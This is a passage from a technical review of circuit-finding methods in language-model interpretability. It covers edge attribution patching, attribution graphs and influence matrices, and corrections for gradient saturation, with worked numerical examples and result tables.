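| Layer 1 → layer 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Layer 2 → output | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Adding the signed scores of each component's outgoing edges gives 1, 5 and 3, which are the total effects. This works in any network, because the gradient at a component's output is the sum of the gradients at all the inputs it feeds. Adding the scores of a component's incoming edges instead estimates the effect of patching everything the component reads.

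Adding the scores of a component's incoming and outgoing edges counts some effects twice. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds the absolute scores of all edges attached to a component to compare edge scores with a method that ranks whole components. In the example, this gives 5 for layer 1 and 6 for layer 2. Layer 2 moves ahead because the effect that passes through it is counted on both an incoming and an outgoing edge.

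### From edge scores to a circuit

Syed and colleagues average each edge's absolute score over many prompt pairs and keep the $k$ edges with the highest averages. Some of these edges may not connect to the output through other kept edges. In the example, the edge from layer 1 to layer 2 has one of the two highest scores, but it has no effect in a circuit that lacks the edge from layer 2 to the output. Greedy construction, which Haklay and colleagues also use, avoids this problem by working backwards from the output.

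Greedy construction picks edges one at a time, so it can miss a set with a higher total score. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) instead used integer linear programming to search for the connected set of edges with the highest total. The totals rose significantly, but the circuits were not much more faithful. The researchers suggest that the scores don't match the true importance of the edges. Another likely reason is that the total doesn't estimate the effect of removing the edges together. In the example, the edge into layer 2 and the edge out of it each score 3, but removing both lowers the output by only 3, not 6.

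Nikankin and colleagues also found that some edges' scores change sign between samples of the data. Over 10 samples, this happened to 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task, and to 6.5% in a Qwen2.5 model answering multiple-choice questions. They tried dropping these edges, and also reserving a minimum share of the circuit for edges with positive scores. Combined with linear programming, these changes beat the greedy baseline in 8 of 12 comparisons on test data, mostly by small margins.

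Removing an edge affects every path that uses it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a method by Brunello and colleagues that removes a single path from the input to the output and leaves the other paths intact, even those that share some of its edges. But GPT-2 small has about 17 million paths, even without distinguishing heads or positions, because a path can pass through or skip each of its 24 attention and MLP blocks.

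### Attribution graphs

Edge attribution patching usually connects whole heads and MLPs, which do many things at once, and its scores are only estimates. Ameisen and colleagues instead build graphs of sparse features in which the edges into each feature add up exactly. An attribution graph explains one output token on one prompt, and they construct it as follows:

1. They replace the MLPs with the features of a cross-layer transcoder. The largest one for their 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active on an average token.
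2. They correct the transcoder's errors. With the transcoder alone, the model predicts the same next token as the original on only about half of a set of test prompts. They therefore add the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's imitation as a constant. On this prompt, all activations and logits then match the original model's.
3. They freeze the attention patterns and the divisors of the normalisers. The only nonlinearity left is the threshold of each feature, which passes on its input if the input is large enough and otherwise outputs zero.
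4. They run a backward pass from the input of each feature and from the output, without letting gradients flow through other features. This gives a weight $w_{s \to t}$ from every earlier node $s$ to the target $t$.
5. They multiply each weight by the source's activation $a_s$ to get the edge.

In symbols,

$$e_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s e_{s \to t},$$

where $h_t$ is the target's input before the threshold. The sources are earlier features, token embeddings and the constant errors. A feature with an input of 10 might receive 7 from one feature, 4 from another and −1 from an error.

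Each edge is a gradient-times-activation score with a reference of zero, but it explains another feature's input instead of the final metric. Freezing makes the sum exact. The weight covers every route through the residual stream and attention heads that doesn't pass through another feature, so the edge measures a direct effect.

A researcher can't tell from an edge weight of 7 in an attribution graph whether the source matters for the output, because the receiving feature may have no effect on the output. To find out, the researcher has to combine the edges along paths to the output. In edge attribution patching, the gradient runs from the metric back to the receiver, so each edge's score already includes the receiver's effect on the metric.

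### The influence matrix

Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge, then divide the edges into each node by their total, so that they sum to 1. Let $A$ be the matrix of these shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. The matrix $A^2$ contains the summed strengths of all paths with two edges, $A^3$ those with three edges, and so on. Adding them all up gives the influence matrix:

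$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The series ends after finitely many terms because edges only run forwards. A single matrix inversion therefore sums over every path without listing any. If the graph includes several possible output tokens, they average the influence on each, weighted by its probability.

In the 1-2-3 network, the output of 6 receives 1 from the embedding, 2 from layer 1 and 3 from layer 2, so the shares are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Layer 2 receives all of its input from layer 1, so that share is 1. The paths to the output are:

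| Path | Strength |
|---|---|
| Embedding → output | 1/6 |
| Layer 1 → output | 1/3 |
| Layer 1 → layer 2 → output | 1 × 1/2 = 1/2 |

The embedding has an influence of 1/6, layer 1 has 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6, and layer 2 has 1/2. These sum to 1.5 instead of 1 because one path has two nodes and counts toward both. The influences of the embedding and layer 1, the nodes without inputs, sum to 1.

The influences are the total effects of 1, 5 and 3 divided by the output. This happens whenever all edges are positive and each active feature's output equals its input. Along a path from $s$ through $t$ to an output $M$, the activation of the middle node cancels:

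$$\frac{a_s w_{s \to t}}{a_t} \cdot \frac{a_t w_{t \to M}}{M} = \frac{a_s\, w_{s \to t}\, w_{t \to M}}{M} .$$

So influence is a normalised total-effect score, and it overlaps between layers for the same reason.

The two can be very different when some edges are negative. Suppose feature F receives +100 from P and −99 from N, which leaves a net input of 1. The output of 10 is the sum of this 1 and 9 from another feature, Q.

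| Feature | Influence | Signed total-effect score | Change in output if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.9 | 9 | −9 |
| F | 0.1 | 1 | −1 |
| P | 0.050 | 100 | −1 |
| N | 0.050 | −99 | +99 |

Removing N raises F to 100, by far the largest effect in the table, yet N has the lowest influence by a small margin. P and N also look interchangeable, although one activates F and the other suppresses it. Taking absolute values discards the signs, and normalising hides that F's small activation results from two large, opposing inputs. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative. N's influence would then be zero, and P's would double to 0.1.

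It also matters whether positions are merged before or after influence is computed. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) apply attribution graphs to models that generate images, where a typical graph has over 10,000 nodes because the same feature appears at many positions. Before computing influence, they merge the copies of each feature by adding their signed edges, which leaves about 900 to 1,000 nodes. This preserves the total exactly, but they note that it can hide cancellation between positions. For example, contributions of +100 and −99 from two positions merge into an edge of 1. If the positions were kept apart, the two copies would take up most of the target's incoming shares.

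### Pruning and what it removes

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph in two steps. They first rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top nodes that account for about 80% of the summed influence. They then recompute the influences, score each remaining edge by multiplying its share by the influence of the receiving node, and keep the top edges that account for 98% of the total score.

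The multiplication is necessary because a share alone doesn't measure an edge's effect on the output. An edge can provide 100% of the input to a feature that barely affects it. The same problem arises in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, with another method whose scores sum to 1 at each node. Picking the highest-scoring edges doesn't work for that method, so the benchmark builds its circuits greedily.

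Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges. The 80% and 98% thresholds have become a common default. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, uses them after limiting each graph to its 7,500 most influential features.

The 80% is only loosely related to the share of the output that the graph explains, because the summed influence counts long paths several times. In the 1-2-3 network, layers 1 and 2 have 89% of the summed influence and the embedding has 11%, but dropping the embedding would remove 17% of the output.

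Two other scores measure how much of the computation a graph captures. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines them for graphs in which the researcher has selected some of the features:

- The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from the selected features, weighted by each node's influence on the output.
- The replacement score is the share of the influence from the input tokens to the output that flows through the selected features.

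Ameisen and colleagues use the same scores to compare features with error nodes across whole graphs. The replacement score is stricter than completeness because a path that starts at an error node adds nothing to it, however many features the path passes through later. If 80% of the input at every step comes from features or embeddings, completeness is 0.8, but only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the influence over two steps avoids error nodes.

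Long paths therefore lower the replacement score. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Ordinary transcoders, whose features write to only one layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37. Their paths tend to be longer because they need a chain of similar features to carry information through many layers. On a question about capital cities, their paths averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 2.3 for the cross-layer transcoder. Shorter paths are easier to read, but they can hide steps that the original model takes.

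For an acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues show how completeness falls as they prune more. The removed nodes count as errors.

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Some relevant features are missing even before pruning, because the graph includes only active ones. For example, Anthropic found features that make a model decline to answer, and features for well-known people that suppress those declining features. If the model answers a question about a famous athlete, it does so partly because the declining features are inactive, and the graph therefore omits them. Researchers can add them by hand, but only if they already suspect which ones matter.

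### Testing influence against ablations

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether influence predicts anything about the original model by ablating every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and recording the activations of later features. They used constrained patching over each feature's own layer and the next two. One feature's influence on another had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.72 with the size of the relative change in the second feature's activation. Influence on the output also predicted the effect of ablations on the model's output probabilities better than direct edges or activations did.

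A correlation of 0.72 is good for a score that requires no ablations, but part of it follows from the experimental setup. Ameisen and colleagues keep attention patterns fixed in their perturbation experiments, and they acknowledge that this makes direct effects between features nearly certain to match the graph. The experiments therefore mainly test whether the graph predicts indirect effects through other features. The comparison also ignores signs, so it can't show whether the graph correctly separates features that activate a target from features that suppress it.

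They also perturbed the original model and the version used to build the graph in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes in activations pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The differences grew over the following layers, which makes long paths less reliable than short ones.

### Averaging edges over many contexts

An attribution graph describes one prompt, but some connections between features are the same on every prompt, because one feature writes a fixed vector to the residual stream and another reads a fixed direction from it. The virtual weight $V_{ij}$ is the dot product of the direction that target feature $j$ reads and the sum of source feature $i$'s output vectors over the layers before $j$. Millions of features share the residual stream, and many pairs have large virtual weights by accident even though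 they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference.

To filter it out, they multiply the virtual weight by statistics of how active the features are. Expected residual attribution (ERA) is the average direct contribution over all tokens, counting only those where the target is active. The target-weighted version (TWERA) gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active:

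$$V^{\text{ERA}}_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(a_j > 0)\, a_i\big]\, V_{ij}, \qquad V^{\text{TWERA}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij} .$$

Suppose that on a tenth of all tokens, the source has an activation of 10 and the target has an activation of 4. On another tenth, the source is inactive and the target has an activation of 1. Both are inactive on all other tokens. ERA is then $0.1 \times 10 = 1$ times the virtual weight, and TWERA is $4/0.5 = 8$ times the virtual weight. If both features became half as common, ERA would halve and TWERA would stay the same. TWERA is therefore better for finding the main inputs of a rare feature, and ERA is better for finding connections that contribute a lot across the whole dataset.

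Ranking connections by TWERA made many more of them interpretable for a feature that promotes the names of games, although this is a qualitative judgment. Ameisen and colleagues describe several weaknesses. Both averages leave out everything that travels through attention heads. TWERA also depends so heavily on which features occur together that pairs with tiny virtual weights can rank near the top. It handles suppression badly because a source that always switches its target off is never active at the same time as the target, so $\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]$ and the score are zero, however negative the virtual weight is.

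### Explaining attention patterns

Freezing attention patterns leaves a large gap in some attribution graphs. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, continues with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word instead of any other.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap by splitting up the attention score, the match between a query and a key before the softmax. The score is linear in the residual stream at each of the two positions. If both residual-stream vectors are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

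$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j \left(f_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, f_j\right) + \dots$$

Here $i$ runs over the features at the query position and $j$ over those at the key position, $f$ is a feature's direction, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. The remaining terms come from biases and reconstruction errors, and including them makes the sum exact.

Scoring pairs also avoids the double counting that gradient times activation causes in products, because it counts each pair's contribution only once. The drawback is the number of terms, since 100 features on each side make 10,000 pairs.

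A researcher also needs to know which heads carry a given edge. Between distant layers, information can pass through a chain of several heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues therefore use sparse autoencoder features of the residual stream at every layer. Each edge then spans only one layer and never passes through more than one head in a row, so they can calculate each head's contribution to it. But the edges now pass through the original MLPs, so they lose the exact linearity of the transcoder graphs.

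In the Aunt Sally example, the heads that carry "Sally" forward match features at the second "Aunt" with general name features and a feature for the names of aunts and uncles at "Sally". Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-and-uncle feature from the keys of the most important heads, roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to edit fewer than half as many, probably because the other heads otherwise compensate.

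The method explains attention scores but not the final attention weights. The softmax normalizes scores across positions, so a head may attend to "Sally" partly because every other word has a low score. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms for those other words, including negative terms, but they have no automatic way to find which terms matter.

### Edges between pieces of the weights

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split a model's own weight matrices into simple pieces called subcomponents, whereas transcoder features describe activations and only imitate the MLPs. Each subcomponent reads one direction from the matrix's input and writes one direction to its output. Its activation is the dot product of the input with the direction it reads. They train the decomposition so that each input requires only a few subcomponents, and removing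 any combination of the others should barely change the model's output.

To score the edge from subcomponent $c'$ to subcomponent $c$, they use

$$\text{attr}(c' \to c) = \left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{*} a_{c'}\; g_{c'} ,$$

where the asterisk means that gradients can't flow through any other subcomponent, which isolates the direct effect, and $g_{c'}$ is the source's estimated causal importance on this input, from 0 to 1. The causal importance removes sources that are active but unnecessary.

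Queries and keys have their own subcomponents, so these graphs can include influence on attention patterns without a separate method. But the edges pass through the model's actual softmaxes and MLP neurons, so they are local estimates and may not sum to the target's activation.

Bushnaq and colleagues also add the signed edges over a whole dataset. They divide the total by the summed causal importance of the source and by the typical size of the target's activation, to make different edges comparable. Since signed edges can cancel, they compute a second version in which the target's absolute activation replaces its activation. By the chain rule, this multiplies each edge by the sign of the target:

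$$\frac{\partial |a_c|}{\partial a_{c'}}\, a_{c'} = \operatorname{sgn}(a_c)\, \frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\, a_{c'} .$$

The second version measures whether a source tends to push the target away from zero. If the source contributes +3 when the target is positive and −3 when the target is negative, the ordinary sum is 0 and the second version is 6. If the target is positive both times, the second version is also 0, whereas a sum of absolute values would still be 6.

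Experiments by Bushnaq and colleagues on a four-layer model with 67 million parameters show how misleading a small graph can be. The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". The researchers first searched for the fewest subcomponents that still predict "her" when all others are switched off. They found six, arranged in two paths. One carries the information that a princess is female to the next position, and the other promotes a pronoun after the verb "lost". With only these six active, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895.

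They then required the prediction to hold when an adversary chooses which of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents to weaken, and by how much. This search kept 150 subcomponents. Under such an attack, the probability of "her" was 0.443 with the larger graph and below 0.0005 with the smaller one. The six subcomponents correspond almost exactly to the strongest edges on the two main paths of the larger graph, so the high scores identified a way to produce the answer but missed the subcomponents that suppress competing predictions.

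## Saturation: when the gradient misses a large effect

Every sum, path and circuit described so far is computed from gradients, so saturation can distort them all. A node in a flat region of the metric scores close to zero, even if patching it has a large effect. Attention is especially prone to this.

### A saturated attention weight

Suppose an attention head compares its query with the keys of several tokens, and the patch changes only one of those keys. Write $s$ for that key's match with the query and $s_j$ for the other matches. The softmax gives the token the weight

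$$w = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + \sum_j e^{s_j}} = \sigma(x), \qquad x = s - \ln \sum_j e^{s_j}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}} .$$

Kramár and colleagues point out that when only one key varies, the softmax is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. Its slope, $\sigma(x)(1 - \sigma(x))$, is 0.25 at $x = 0$ but only 0.000045 at $x = 10$.

Let the metric be the attention weight, with $x = 10$ on the original prompt and $x = 0$ on the second prompt. Patching the key lowers the weight from 0.99995 to 0.5, a change of −0.49995. The gradient estimate is 0.000045 × (−10) = −0.00045, about 1,100 times too small.

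In the other direction, from 0 to 10, the true change is +0.49995. The gradient estimate is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, which is five times the true change and more than an attention weight can change. Swapping the two prompts therefore makes the score about 5,500 times larger in magnitude, although the true effect only changes sign.

### How saturation distorts totals

Suppose a model has three heads, and the metric is the sum of their attention weights over all positions. At each of ten positions, head A puts nearly all its attention on one token, and the patch causes that attention to be split among tokens. Heads B and C already split their attention before the patch, and they matter at only one position each.

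| Head | Change in $x$ | Positions | True effect | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 to 0 | 10 | −5.00 | −0.0045 |
| B | 0 to −0.5 | 1 | −0.12 | −0.125 |
| C | 0 to 10 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.5 |

A has by far the largest effect but the smallest total score. It would need about 275 saturated positions to match B's score from a single position. Summing absolute values or taking the maximum doesn't help, because the individual scores are already wrong. Exact patching of the top-ranked heads would show that C's score is inflated, but A would probably rank too low to be patched. The check on each layer's total can show that something is missing, but not which nodes are responsible.

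### Recomputing the attention weights

Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP*, avoids the problem for queries and keys by computing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after it. Let $w_{tk}$ be the weight that the head at position $t$ gives to token $k$. For the query at position $t$, the score is

$$\sum_k \left(\tilde{w}_{tk} - w_{tk}\right) \frac{\partial M}{\partial w_{tk}} ,$$

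where $\tilde{w}_{tk}$ is the weight that results from combining the second prompt's query with the original keys. A key can affect every position that is able to attend to it, so its score also adds up the changes over those positions.

In the sigmoid example, this gives exactly −0.49995. Haklay and colleagues recompute the softmax in the same way for their edges between positions.

The query scores take about as much computation as the attention in one forward pass. Recomputing every attention pattern for every key would take far longer, with the time growing as the cube of the prompt's length. But most of that work is unnecessary, because changing one key alters only each query's match with that key and rescales the query's other attention weights by a common factor. With a faster method for keys that skips this work, the whole correction takes less computation than two forward passes.

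Kramár and colleagues compared estimated and true ranks on Pythia-12B, using a prompt pair about the countries of Barcelona and Beijing. Ordinary attribution patching gave low ranks to many queries and keys with large effects. Patching these nodes often changed the attention weights substantially, as expected if saturation was the cause. The correction removed most of these false negatives. The experiments test only the ranking, so they don't show how accurate the corrected effect sizes are.

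The correction repairs only the softmax that a query or key feeds into directly. If an early head affects the answer by changing where a head ten layers later attends, the early head's score still depends on the gradient of that later softmax.

### Metrics that are flat on the original prompt

Sometimes the metric itself causes the problem. The KL divergence, for example, has zero gradient with respect to every node on the original run. Taking gradients at other points can avoid this.

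Suppose the divergence is $x^2$ for a patch of size $x$, and the full patch has size 1. The true effect is 1, but the gradient at $x = 0$ predicts 0. At $x = 0.5$, the gradient is 1, which gives the correct prediction. At any point between the original and patched activations, the gradient is at least nonzero.

This matters because the KL divergence works for any task and doesn't require the researcher to choose which answers to compare. But it has no sign, so it can't distinguish nodes that support the correct answer from nodes that oppose it.

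### Gradients along the path between prompts

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, apply the idea of integrated gradients to edge attribution patching. Their method, EAP-IG, runs the model on several blends of the two prompts and averages the gradients:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (a'_u - a_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_v} M\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right) .$$

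Here $z$ and $z'$ are the token embeddings of the original and second prompts, and $m$ is usually 5. The gradients at all edges come from the same $m$ blends, so the number of forward and backward passes doesn't grow with the number of edges.

Unlike true integrated gradients, these scores needn't sum to the change in the metric, because the formula multiplies the sender's total change by an average gradient, while the sender's output may change at different rates along the path. All components also change together along the path, so the score doesn't estimate the effect of patching one edge alone.

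With only five points, their placement matters. In the sigmoid example, the formula's spacing puts them at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, which gives a prediction of −0.251, half the true effect. Taking the gradient at the midpoint of each fifth of the path, at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, gives −0.499.

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits from ordinary edge attribution patching, EAP-IG and exact activation patching on six tasks with GPT-2 small. With the task's own metric, EAP-IG matched or beat the ordinary method on all six:

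- On subject-verb agreement, the ordinary method's circuits had no faithfulness at all until they included 1,000 edges. It had missed the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP, which is essential for this task.
- On naming the country of a capital city, EAP-IG's faithfulness was at least 0.2 higher at every circuit size.
- On the John and Mary task, both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits from exact patching quickly exceeded 0.8. EAP-IG with the KL divergence did not have this shortfall.

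Better estimates of individual edges explain only part of this. EAP-IG's scores correlated more strongly with exact patching, with correlations above 0.8 on every task, but their total error wasn't consistently smaller. Over all edges, the ordinary method's ranking agreed better with exact patching. EAP-IG was better mainly at identifying the top 50 or so edges, which matter most for a small circuit.

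EAP-IG's scores also differ greatly from those of RelP, which replaces gradients with relevance coefficients. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) applied both methods to five models and six tasks. The rank correlation between their component scores on the same example averaged only 0.36. For the same task, the two methods' circuits shared 23% of their combined components, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. At least one method must often be far from the true ranking, even though both are meant to improve on the plain gradient.

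### Choosing a path that avoids flat regions

A straight path can spend much of its length in flat regions. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, examined one edge on the John and Mary task and found that the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. Their method chooses the path step by step, moving the activation in the direction that brings the model's output closest to its output with the second prompt's activation:

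$$\gamma_{j+1} = \gamma_j - \frac{g_j}{\lVert g_j \rVert}, \qquad g_j = \nabla_{\gamma_j} \lVert G(\gamma_j) - G(a'_u) \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\gamma_j$ is the activation after $j$ steps and $G$ is the model's output. It then averages the gradients at these points and multiplies the average by $a'_u - a_u$, as before.

Zhang and colleagues tested circuits that keep 2.5% of GPT-2 small's edges:

| Method | John and Mary: faithfulness | Time | Year task: faithfulness | Time |
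|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary edge scores | 56.9% | 13 s | 96.3% | 12 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 50 s | 97.6% | 44 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 233 s | 99.8% | 211 s |

The gain on the John and Mary task is large, but avoiding flat regions may not explain it. A flat stretch correctly contributes almost nothing to an integral, because the metric barely changes there. It causes errors only when too few points fall on the steep part. EAP-IG and EAP-GP both used five steps in this comparison, but EAP-GP took more computing time, and EAP-IG might have done better with the same amount of time.

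The adaptive path also has weaknesses. Every step has length 1, so the update rule doesn't ensure that the path ends at the second prompt's activation. Because the path can bend, multiplying an average gradient by the straight-line difference no longer gives a path integral. Zhang and colleagues found that faithfulness sometimes fell when they used more than five steps, and they suggest that the path starts to oscillate near its end.

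### One gradient at the midpoint

A single gradient can be much more accurate if the researcher takes it halfway between the two activations:

$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla M\!\left(a + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta\right) \cdot \delta .$$

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses this estimate for patching the entire residual-stream vector at one location. It shows that the error is third order in $\delta$, because the curvature terms on either side of the midpoint are equal and cancel when one endpoint is subtracted from the other.

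When the sigmoid's input moves from 1 to 0, its output changes by −0.231. The gradient at the start gives an estimate of −0.197, an error of 15%, while the gradient at the midpoint gives −0.235, an error of 2%. For the move from 10 to 0, however, the midpoint estimate is only −0.066, because the slope at 5 is much lower than the average slope over the path.

The curvature terms cancel only if the patch covers the whole change. If a researcher patches one direction within the vector but uses the gradient from the midpoint of the full change, a second-order error remains. Each node also needs a separate run of the model with that node's activation set to the midpoint, so the method isn't suited to scoring millions of nodes.

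### Adding the second-order term

Zhang and Wang keep the gradient on the original prompt and add the next term of the Taylor expansion:

$$\hat{\Delta}_2 = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta .$$

The matrix $H$ of second derivatives would be enormous, but the formula needs only its product with $\delta$. The first backward pass computes the gradient $\nabla M$, and the second differentiates the number $\nabla M \cdot \delta$, which gives $H\delta$ without building $H$. On Pythia-410M, adding the second pass raised the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

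If the second derivatives change by at most $L_3$ per unit of distance along the patch, the remaining error is at most $L_3 \lVert\delta\rVert^3 / 6$. For large patches, Zhang and Wang split the change into $K$ equal steps and recompute both terms at the start of each:

$$\hat{\Delta}_K = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \left[ \nabla M(a_k) \cdot \frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\, \delta^{\top} H(a_k)\, \delta \right], \qquad a_k = a + \frac{k}{K}\,\delta .$$

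The bound on the error then shrinks with the square of $K$. Applied to the sigmoid, the methods give:

| Method | From 10 to 0 | From 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| True change | −0.49995 | 0.49995 |
| Gradient at the start | −0.00045 | 2.5 |
| One second-order step | −0.0027 | 2.5 |
| Five second-order steps | −0.451 | 0.551 |
| Ten second-order steps | −0.495 | 0.505 |

One step barely helps at $x = 10$, because the sigmoid's curvature there is almost as small as its slope. A fully saturated point therefore needs several steps. One step from 0 changes nothing, because the curvature there is zero.

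To decide which nodes need the correction, Zhang and Wang compute a reliability score, the size of the second-order term relative to the first-order estimate:

$$R = \frac{\lvert \delta^{\top} H \delta \rvert}{2\, \lvert \nabla M \cdot \delta \rvert} .$$

A high $R$ means that the estimate is unreliable, and the suggested threshold for flagging a node is about 0.3. For the move from 10 to 0, $R$ is 5, which correctly flags the node even though a single correction step would fail. But a low $R$ does not guarantee an accurate estimate. For the move from 0 to 10, $R$ is 0, although the estimate is five times too large.

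In tests on heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, the threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of all components. These included 89% of the components whose estimates were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. The threshold worked much better after the researchers excluded the quarter of components with the smallest patches or effects, which matter least for a ranking.

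### Results of the second-order correction

Zhang and Wang compared each method with exact patching of one attention head at a time. The table shows each method's average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The integrated gradients method here changes one head at a time, unlike EAP-IG.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
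|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, John and Mary | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, John and Mary | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | – |
| Pythia-410M, John and Mary | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 |

The correction works very well for GPT-2 and Llama on the John and Mary task, but for Pythia-410M the error more than doubles with one step. Zhang and Wang explain that the patches in that model are too large for the Taylor expansion, so the second-order term overshoots. With five steps, the error falls to only slightly below that of attribution patching.

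The remaining errors are puzzling because, with enough small steps, both the multi-step correction and integrated gradients should converge on the true effect of patching a head. On the factual questions, they agree closely with each other but still have errors of about 41% and 64%. On Pythia-410M's John and Mary prompts, raising the number of points for integrated gradients from 10 to 35 didn't reduce the error. Coarse steps therefore seem an unlikely explanation. The patch the researchers measured may differ from the change they integrated, in which case part of the remaining error is not due to saturation.

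There is also little evidence that the correction is more accurate than integrated gradients. When each method used ten backward passes per head, the correction was significantly better in two of nine comparisons and tied in the other seven. Zhang and Wang emphasise that it beat 35-point integrated gradients on Pythia-410M's John and Mary prompts, at 18.03% against 18.47%. But ten-point integrated gradients did better than both, at 17.26%.

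Speed is the stronger argument for the correction. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task on Llama-3.1-8B, because each head needs its own passes. One second-order step took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours on their larger models. They attribute the difference to processing all heads in one batch, although a batched correction also includes curvature that a head shares with other heads.

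In GPT-2, the correction can change whether a circuit includes attention head 11 of layer 4. The head's true effect on the John and Mary task is 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads. Attribution patching estimates 0.174 and ranks it 27th, so a circuit of the top 20 heads would leave it out. One second-order step recovers only about 40% of the missing effect, but it raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, which is enough to include the head. The reliability score of 1.32 correctly flags the original estimate as unreliable.

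Zhang and Wang also scored edges one at a time and evaluated the resulting circuits on the MIB benchmark. In five of six model-task combinations, the multi-step version beat ordinary edge scores and EAP-IG on both of the benchmark's measures. The exception was Gemma-2-2B on the John and Mary task, where EAP-IG scored 3.29 on one measure and the multi-step version scored 2.15 (higher is better).

For sparse features, first-order scores may need little correction. At two layers of GPT-2 small, their correlation with exact patching was at least 0.9996.

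### Is the problem local or downstream?

Kramár and colleagues locate saturation at the softmax that a query or key feeds into. Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error in attribution patching comes from the network's later response to a patch, and that local corrections are therefore incomplete. Much of this disagreement arises because they study different nodes.

A query or key is an input to its head's softmax, so a saturated softmax directly distorts its score. Zhang and Wang patch a head's output, which comes after that softmax, so any error in the output's score must come from later parts of the network. These include the softmaxes of later heads, which can also be saturated.

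For neurons, the choice is between patching the number that enters the activation function and patching the number that leaves it. Kramár and colleagues chose the output because the metric responds to it more linearly. Zhang and Wang's measurements on Pythia-410M support that choice:

| Node | Typical error, attribution patching | After one second-order step |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron, before its activation function | 35.2% | 11.7% |
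| Neuron, after its activation function | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Attention head output | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Residual stream | 45.4% | 13.6% |

The rows for neurons differ only in whether the patch passes through the neuron's own activation function. So most of the error for neurons seems to be local, contrary to Zhang and Wang's general conclusion.

Their main evidence against a local explanation is that the curvature of the activation function hardly correlates with the curvature of the metric, and that using it as a correction produces errors above 750%. But this comparison leaves out a factor. If a neuron computes $f(z)$ and the rest of the network turns this into $g(f(z))$, the second derivative is

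$$g''(f(z))\, f'(z)^2 + g'(f(z))\, f''(z) .$$

The local part is $g' f''$, but they test only $f''$. A neuron with a strongly curved activation function has little effect on the metric's curvature if the later network barely responds to it. Their result shows that $f''$ alone is a poor correction, but local curvature could still be important.

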